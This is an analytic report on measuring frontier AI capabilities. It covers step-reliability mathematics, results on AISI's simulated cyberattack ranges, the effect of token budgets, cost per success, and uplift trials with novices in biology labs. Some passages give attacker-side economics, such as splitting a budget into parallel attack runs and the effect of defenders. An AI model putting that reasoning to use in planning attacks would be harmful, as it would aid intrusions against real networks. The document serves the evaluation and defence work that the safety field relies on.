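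Partial scores can fail to show a sudden jump in capability. If the unreliable step comes last, improving it raises the average number of steps completed per run only from 8.6 to 9.4.

With the other nine steps fixed at 99%, end-to-end success is 0.91 times the reliability of the bottleneck step, so multiplying the steps does not itself cause a jump. If the bottleneck step improves gradually over three years, so does the whole task. A jump requires that step to improve quickly, perhaps because a model learns the missing skill abruptly or someone gives it a tool that does the step. It also requires that there be no second bottleneck. If two steps are at 1% and eight are at 99%, raising one of the two to 90% increases the chance of finishing from 0.009% to 0.8%, and then raising the other to 90% increases it to 75%. An evaluator who saw only the first improvement might well conclude that it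 hadn't mattered.

Learning to correct mistakes improves every step at once. Agents still seem to have a lot to gain from this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. (It treats the fall as a rising hazard, but if the averages include steps taken after the first error, they partly measure the failure to recover.)

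An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and never fixes a mistake finishes the task 19% of the time. If it learned to catch and fix half its mistakes, it would finish 44% of the time, and if it fixed nine in ten, 85%. Fixing nine in ten cuts the error rate tenfold, which lengthens the horizon by about 3.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that single improvement would equal about 13 months of ordinary progress.

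More computation while the model works can have a similar effect. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, DeepSeek-V3 failed within a handful of steps when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart managed more than 100, at least four doublings in the number of steps. The reasoning model had extra training as well as room to reason before answering, so the gain can't be credited to computation alone, and writing out intermediate results helps unusually much with a running sum. But users can quickly raise a model's computation budget, and a test on a small budget measures only what the model can do on that budget.

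Better software around an unchanged model also helps. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same tool-using model on the same task and found that the successful runs stayed closer to a common sequence of tool calls. A simple monitor checked runs partway through and restarted the third that had strayed furthest, which raised success among those runs by a modest 8.8 percentage points. The exact puzzle solver that Guo and colleagues gave their models helped far more, because it took over the part that the models were bad at.

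These changes can happen without a new release. A model that passed its tests in January may be considerably more capable in June because its users have better tools or larger budgets, even though its weights are the same.

Finally, a steady rise looks like a jump to anyone who tests too rarely. With a constant hazard and a four-month doubling time, a task at 1% success reaches 56% a year later. An evaluator who tests every four months would also see 10% and 32%, but one who tests once a year would see only the 1% and the 56%. Developers create the same gap when they train only a few sizes of model. PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so nobody could observe how performance changed between those sizes. Wei answers that developers do train models in steps like these, so the surprise is real even if a finer series would have been smooth.

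Frequent releases don't remove the problem altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, up from 5.3. With a constant hazard, success on a 12-hour task would have risen from 21% to 50%, compared with 36% if the horizon had kept doubling every four months. Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, and the model reached half of that by February. But Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap widely, so some of this jump may be measurement error.

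## What do simulated multi-step cyberattacks show?

METR's data record whether an agent finished a task, but not how many steps it completed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records both when it tests models on simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where an attack has a fixed sequence of steps. These results allow a direct test of S = p^n, because if every step were equally reliable, a model's average progress would determine how often it finishes.

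### Two undefended networks

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The score for each run is the number of steps completed. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

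Each run has a budget of 100 million input and output tokens combined. The agent learns whether it has finished, but not how much progress it has made (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

Claude Opus 4.6 never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished twice as often. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that result and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) compares it with the most capable American models of the time.

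| Model | Average steps completed | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not stated | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Best American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26–88% and 35–93% |

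With ten runs per model, the intervals are very wide. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, they would still differ by at least three finishes 37% of the time.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Neither the first Mythos checkpoint nor any earlier model could complete it, but the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 runs. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the early failures were weak evidence about skill with industrial systems. A bottleneck near the start can prevent a test from measuring what a model could do in later steps.

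### Do the figures fit equal step reliability?

If the first Mythos checkpoint has a 30% chance of finishing, then p^32 = 0.3 and p is 96.3%. The average number of steps completed should be

p × (1 − S) / (1 − p)

which comes to 18, not 22. Starting from the average instead, 22 steps imply a p of 97.6% and a 46% chance of finishing. At 46%, three finishes or fewer in ten runs would happen about a quarter of the time, so the mismatch could easily be bad luck.

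Claude Opus 4.6's results fit less well. An average of 16 steps implies a 22% chance of finishing, so the chance that none of ten runs would finish is only 9%. The ten runs also got surprisingly far given that none finished. When every step is equally reliable, a run is more likely to fail at an earlier step than at a later one, because fewer runs reach the later step. Unfinished runs should therefore average fewer than 15.5 completed steps, whatever the value of p. The next table compares this prediction with the results. The last row assumes that the 28.5-step average covers the two models that finished 6 and 7 runs.

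| Model | Finishing rate implied by average steps | Actual finishing rate | Predicted average steps in unfinished runs | Actual average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 0% | 11.6 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 10% | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 46% | 30% | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | 80% | 65% | 14.9 | 22 |

In all four rows, an evaluator who put average progress into the equal-reliability formula would have overestimated the models' chance of finishing. The unfinished runs also got further than predicted. For Opus 4.6, no single value of p gives more than a 1% chance of ten unfinished runs that average 16 steps. The other rows are weaker evidence individually, but they all deviate from the prediction in the same direction.

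### Hard steps or too few tokens?

A single hard step in the middle would produce this pattern. Suppose a model always completes the first 17 steps, has a 30% chance of completing step 18, and always completes the rest. It would finish 30% of runs and average 21.5 steps, very close to the first Mythos checkpoint's results. The real steps are surely not this simple.

Some models seem to stall at particular places. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that these records don't show why. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

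The token budget could also explain why runs stop partway. An agent in these tests can retry a failed step until its tokens run out, so p is the chance of getting past a step within the budget. Suppose that Opus 4.6 can complete every step, but each takes a random number of tokens, averaging 6.25 million, with completions following a Poisson process. The agent would complete 16 steps on average before reaching 100 million tokens, and would finish fewer than one run in 3,000, even though it could finish every run with enough tokens.

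The same explanation doesn't work for Mythos Preview. It averaged 22 steps, and if slowness were the only thing holding it back, it would finish about 3% of runs, so three finishes in ten would be very unlikely. Its runs must have differed more than random variation in speed allows, perhaps because some got stuck.

AISI found that the first Mythos checkpoint was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with more tokens. The newer checkpoint had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of tokens, it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint therefore gained less than a tenth of a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, but at a low score. The three other models they tested were still improving.

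### How larger token budgets raise success

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. They found that models released since November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

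Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In an illustration from AISI, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The extra tokens let the model retry a failed step more times and spend longer looking for another route.

The line can't keep rising forever. AISI also warns that its samples are too small to give precise success rates. More tokens help much less on some other tasks. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and gained only 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase added about 12 points.

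A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators run many tasks many times.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small token budgets because runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that can no longer succeed.

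The token budget with the highest success rate per run may not be the most efficient for an attacker. In AISI's illustration, one run of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. The same tokens would cover 25 runs of 2 million, and if each succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. The 72% figure assumes that the runs are independent, which would be false if the model always solved a few of the tasks and never solved the rest. A network attack also requires the agent to work step by step in a lasting environment, and McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over parallel attempts helped least on tasks of that kind, such as software engineering.

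### Cyber time horizons

AISI also estimates time horizons from a suite of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks. It uses the 80% horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes of an expert's time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which would make them 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which would make them almost six times as long after a year. Leaving out any one model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data for software tasks, also at 80% success, give a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off or part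 of a faster trend.

The suite can no longer measure how far ahead Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and few human completion times for each. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time when it had no token limit. If AISI removed the limit for the whole suite, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

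The token limit keeps the horizons measurable, but it also means that a model gets a longer horizon if it learns to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, even if it could already solve them with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer tokens on AISI's self-contained cyber tasks, so some of the growth in horizons probably comes from using tokens more efficiently.

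A long horizon on separate tasks also doesn't guarantee success on a range. Suppose, conservatively, that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of ten-hour tasks. If the chance of failure is the same for each hour of task length, it would solve 81% of 20-hour tasks. But GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 runs, even with 40 times as many tokens as in the horizon tests. If its true success rate were 81%, the chance of three or fewer successes in ten runs would be less than 1 in 1,000. As with the chained maths problems, doing well on the separate pieces wasn't enough. The range may contain a harder step than the suite does, but an evaluator couldn't have known that from the suite's results alone.

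### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Results from the ranges alone can't answer this question. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint had been equally good, a split at least as uneven as zero finishes and three would occur 21% of the time. One at least as uneven as zero and six would occur about 1% of the time, so that result is much better evidence that the newer checkpoint was an improvement. But it doesn't show whether the improvement was faster than expected.

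*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, which had been rising in a straight line since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some of the comparisons used the earlier Mythos checkpoint, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, so those benchmarks couldn't have shown a large gap.

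The index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An attacker must also find a weakness, and Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance there. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

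If the chance of completing an attack is the chance of finding a weakness multiplied by the chance of exploiting it, Mythos Preview greatly improved one of those factors, and the other may already have been high. Completed attacks could then rise sharply, because no second bottleneck would limit them. On a benchmark from Irregular that counts only complete runs, Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

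For AISI's ranges, Epoch AI's index uses the average share of steps completed rather than the share of attacks completed, so a run that stops at step 22 of 32 counts as 69% of a success. Epoch AI also left out the newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed. Seven months is therefore an estimate of how far ahead the model's general skill was, and its chance of finishing a particular attack may have risen more or less than that lead suggests.

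By July, Mythos Preview looked less like an exception, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) updated the index and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend.

### Zero Energy

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones. It failed every attempt at a harder range that AISI calls Zero Energy. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

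Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. They spent five months on it and expected it to last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for both models:

| Model | Completed runs solved | 95% confidence interval | Median time | Median cost |
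|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The rise is fast even on cautious assumptions. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had a 10% chance of success and GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance, the bottom of its interval. With a constant hazard, the time horizon would have to grow about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. That would take 11 months if the horizon doubled every four months, but AISI published the results within five months of Sol's release.

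A new skill may explain the speed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. On a network without a planted route, that kind of research may be the bottleneck step. But AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

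Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller rise across 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller rise is expected when results are averaged over many tasks.

AISI can't calculate a step reliability for Zero Energy as it can for The Last Ones, because Zero Energy has no planned route and so no fixed number of steps. A model that finds a shorter way in has fewer chances to fail. A configuration mistake also let the models start closer to the goal than AISI intended. They had access to some internal systems but no passwords, much like an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI's next version will test breaking in and moving around inside separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

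### What happens when someone is watching?

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has a security team that responds to an attack. Zero Energy has automatic controls, but Thesis9 points out that nobody was there to notice the intruder and shut it out. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions.

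Other evaluators' tests have the same gap. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI agent that took over both of the professional training networks it attacked when nobody opposed it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests need active defenders. RAND also saw a model save time and money by building on another model's earlier break-in. Tests that restore the range to a clean state before each run would miss this.

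Defenders add another chance of failure to every step. Suppose a security team has a 2% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, which would end the attack. A model that finishes 30% of undefended runs would then finish about 16%. If the team's chance is 5% per step, the figure drops to about 6%. These numbers assume that the model behaves the same way with defenders present. A model that tries to stay hidden might do better, or it might fail more often because it has to avoid the quickest methods. Results from AISI's ranges don't show which is more likely, because the ranges don't penalise activity that defenders would notice.

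Speed would also matter on a defended network. Both models succeeded in every attempt on the undefended one, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. If a security team had a 5% chance per hour of catching an intruder, GPT-6 Astra would go unnoticed for its median time in 11% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 45%.

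## Does help with single steps add up to help with a whole attack?

So far, the AI systems in these tests have worked alone. An attacker can also do part of the work and use AI for the rest, so evaluators also measure uplift. One way is to divide the success rate of people who have the AI system by that of similar people who don't. If 6% finish a task with AI and 2% finish without it, the uplift ratio is 3.

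The chain rule holds for both groups, so the ratio for the whole task is the product of the ratios for the steps:

U = S_AI / S_0 = u1 × u2 × … × un

Here S_AI and S_0 are the success rates for the whole task with and without AI, and each u is a step's success rate with AI divided by its success rate without AI. If AI raises the success rate at each of ten steps by a fifth, people complete the whole task 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as often.

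### How far the ratios can multiply

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so a step that already works 90% of the time can improve by at most 11%, and a task that people already finish 25% of the time can't have an uplift ratio above 4. The table shows ten-step tasks in which AI raises each step's success rate by a fifth, capped at 100%.

| Step reliability without AI | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Uplift ratio | Gain in percentage points |
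|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 17.5% | 6.2 | 14.7 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 55.7 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 100% | 2.9 | 65.1 |

The first three rows have the same ratio, but in the first row almost everyone still fails. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an early pilot study, instead uses an absolute standard, counting uplift as real when AI raises an untrained person's skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently. By that standard, the first row probably shows no uplift.

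Help with easy steps does little to raise the chance of success while a bottleneck step remains, but a person and a model with different bottlenecks can succeed much more often together than either can alone. Suppose a task has two steps. The person succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and the model's rates are reversed. Either alone would finish the task 9% of the time. If the person does the first step and the model does the second, they finish 81% of the time. An evaluator who tested only the model would measure the 9% success rate. But the person has to know which step to hand over and whether to trust the result, and a novice may not know either of these things.

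Conversely, a large gain at one step can mostly disappear at the next. Suppose 40 out of 100 people are skilled. Without AI, only the skilled people pass step 1, and half of those pass step 2, so 20 finish. If AI gets everyone past step 1 but doesn't help with step 2, which unskilled people pass 10% of the time, then 26 people finish, of whom 20 are skilled and 6 are unskilled.

The uplift ratio is 2.5 at step 1 but only 1.3 for the whole task. At step 2, the success rate falls from 50% to 26% with AI, a ratio of 0.52. AI made nobody worse at step 2, but the people who reach it with AI are less skilled on average than those who reach it without AI. An evaluator who measured only step 1 would greatly overestimate the uplift, and one who measured only step 2 would conclude that AI makes people worse at the task.

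### Estimating the damage from an attack

Murray and colleagues' answer to tests of isolated capabilities was to model the whole path from a capability to its harm. Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The study calculates the chance of success from the stages of the attack, which it takes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It first estimates each factor for a world with little or no AI, using case studies and reports on real attacks. It then estimates how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two hacking benchmarks. Finally, a computer draws thousands of combinations from the estimators' ranges to produce a range for the total.

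Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each make 50% more attempts, raises the success rate to 3% and increases the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage rises to about $59 million, almost three times as much, although no single factor rose by more than half. The success rate can't exceed 100%, but the numbers of groups and attempts have no such limit, so AI could multiply the damage many times without making any single attack more likely to succeed.

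The best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. A system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks would increase it significantly more. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Of the 14 tactics in the catalogue, the largest gains were in getting into a system, running malicious code on it, and doing the final damage.

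These results depend on judgement. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. To get more estimates, the team had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities but often predicted less uplift in the quantities, and their estimates were more confident. Agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either is right, since both sets of estimates rest on guesses about how a benchmark score translates into real attacks.

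As in Mueller's estimate of nuclear terrorism, small errors at each stage multiply into a large one. An error that the expert makes equally with and without AI cancels out of the uplift ratio, but an error in judging how much AI helps at each stage remains. The factors can also affect each other. For example, if AI attracts many inexperienced attackers, the average success rate may fall even though AI helps every attacker. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

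### Looking for the costliest stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is a steep drop in the time, money or expertise needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. Finding an unknown software flaw, for instance, can take an expert months.

Their method has four parts. They first choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing and malware. Next, they use records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of relative costs to find bottlenecks, which are the stages of an attack that are hard or expensive for the attacker. These aren't always the stages with the lowest success rate. They then test a model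 on the bottleneck skills, and finally combine the results into a score for how much cheaper the model makes an attack.

The work required at each stage adds up, whereas the probabilities of success multiply. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, 60 of them spent finding a flaw. If AI cuts those 60 days to six, the attack takes 46 days, and the attacker can make 2.2 times as many attempts in a year. Speeding up a ten-day stage tenfold instead would only reduce the total to 91 days. Even if finding the flaw took no time, the other 40 days would remain, so the attacker could make at most 2.5 times as many attempts.

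Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

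Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that current AI would mainly let them work faster and at greater scale. They suggest that the model did best at avoiding detection because those challenges depend less on long sequences of commands with perfect syntax. Many of its failures were small syntax errors, which mattered most in tasks with many steps.

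However, a success rate is weak evidence of how much effort a model saves an attacker. A model that is right 40% of the time may save little if the attacker has to check every answer, while one that is right 6% of the time may save a lot if the answer is easy to check and would otherwise take months to find. There are also few challenges for each skill, and the model could run only 30 commands in each challenge. Rodriguez and colleagues say that AI shows significant potential in reconnaissance, the first stage of an attack. Attackers in their records used AI for it, but the model scored only 11% on gathering information.

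This method and Murray and colleagues' models highlight different stages of an attack. Google DeepMind's researchers think evaluators neglect evasion and keeping a foothold in the network, while Murray and colleagues find the most uplift in getting in, running code and causing damage. These findings don't quite contradict each other, because the first method is used to find savings and the second to find increases in expected damage. But defenders who relied on only one method could well choose different things to protect first depending on which one they used.

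### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both methods need evidence about what people do with AI. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest trial of this in biology and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

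Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

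All three core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it. The next table can divide that result into two steps because anyone who completed all three tasks must have completed the cell task.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the cell task | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Completed the other two, among those who completed the cell task | 4 of 53 (8%) | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.63 |
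| Completed all three | 4 of 77 (5%) | 5 of 76 (7%) | 0.79 |

The first two ratios multiply to give the third. The AI group's lead in the cell task therefore didn't last to the end. If the 53 people in that group who succeeded at the cell task had finished at the same rate as those in the other group, about six would have completed everything instead of four. A difference of two people is far too small to explain. AI may have helped less able people through the cell task, as in the example of the 100 people, or the difference may be chance.

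The AI group completed the cell task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of the DNA task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer summary, shows the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps.

Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at every later step. A better analysis measures how far each person got. By that measure, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

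### Could the trial have detected a gain?

Hardly anyone in either group completed the trial's core tasks, so the trial could not detect a moderate gain. Before it began, the team assumed that 19% of people would complete them without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

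Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the 6.6% success rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' expected ratio of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%). The trial does rule out the absolute gain they expected, since a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 finishers in the AI group, and there were four. So the trial is good evidence that novices with mid-2025 AI rarely completed the tasks, but it leaves the ratio very uncertain.

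To get a more precise estimate, the team used a statistical model, chosen after the results were in, to pool all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. The model estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team concludes that uplift per task is probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6.

That limit applies to one task, and a real project requires several. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three successive tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. The pooled model's estimate for completing the three core tasks is much lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the true ratio is 1.32, a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, about 26 times as many as Active Site had.

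The trial was also simpler than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and make each stage's product good enough for the next. These extra steps would lower the chance of success with and without AI, and the trial didn't measure how much AI helps with them.

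On the other hand, the trial may underestimate what AI could do for a determined person. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, explains in a note for METR that a trial like this measures both the model's ability and people's skill at using it. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help diagnose problems. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at the cell task, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped.

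Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. Righetti writes that finding people who can run such a trial is harder than funding it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year.

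### Better plans and faster work

When few participants finish a task, researchers can instead measure something that everyone produces, such as a written plan. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a list of requirements. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift.

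That is a ratio of average scores, not of success rates, and the two ratios can be very different. Suppose a plan has ten necessary parts and works only if all ten are right. If each part is right with a probability equal to the average score, independently of the others, a plan has about a one in a million chance of working without Claude and a 1% chance with it. The uplift ratio would be about 10,000. But if every plan gets the same essential part wrong, no plan works in either group. The average scores could be the same in both cases. Even a good plan has to be carried out, and most of Active Site's novices failed at that stage.

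*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can do at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background did longer tasks that involved programming, typically completing only one each. This design can measure help with separate parts of a project, but it can't show whether the same person would get through all of them.

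METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured speed on one whole task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model extra training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

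Every participant's script has a running time, so the trial gets useful data even from those who do badly. But the result applies to a single task on which partial improvement counts, and in an attack it usually doesn't. How much a speed-up of 1.8 would raise an attacker's chance of success depends on the deadline. It would let someone who needs 12 hours finish in the eight they have, but it may make no difference to someone who has a month.

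The pilot also had no group without AI, so its 1.8 is the speed-up from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be with no AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8).

Comparing two models avoids a problem METR described in a February 2026 update on its trials with software developers. Those trials required developers to do some of their work without AI, and developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. METR concluded that it was likely missing data on the most active users of AI, and expected the problem to grow as models improve. Evaluators who want a group without AI for a dangerous capability evaluation may have the same trouble recruiting skilled participants.

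### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

The AI group in Active Site's trial got further but didn't finish more often. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to see at a glance whether cells are healthy, which people pick up by doing and watching and which text can't easily teach. If a lack of this skill is what stops people, better advice on everything else will hardly raise the number who finish.

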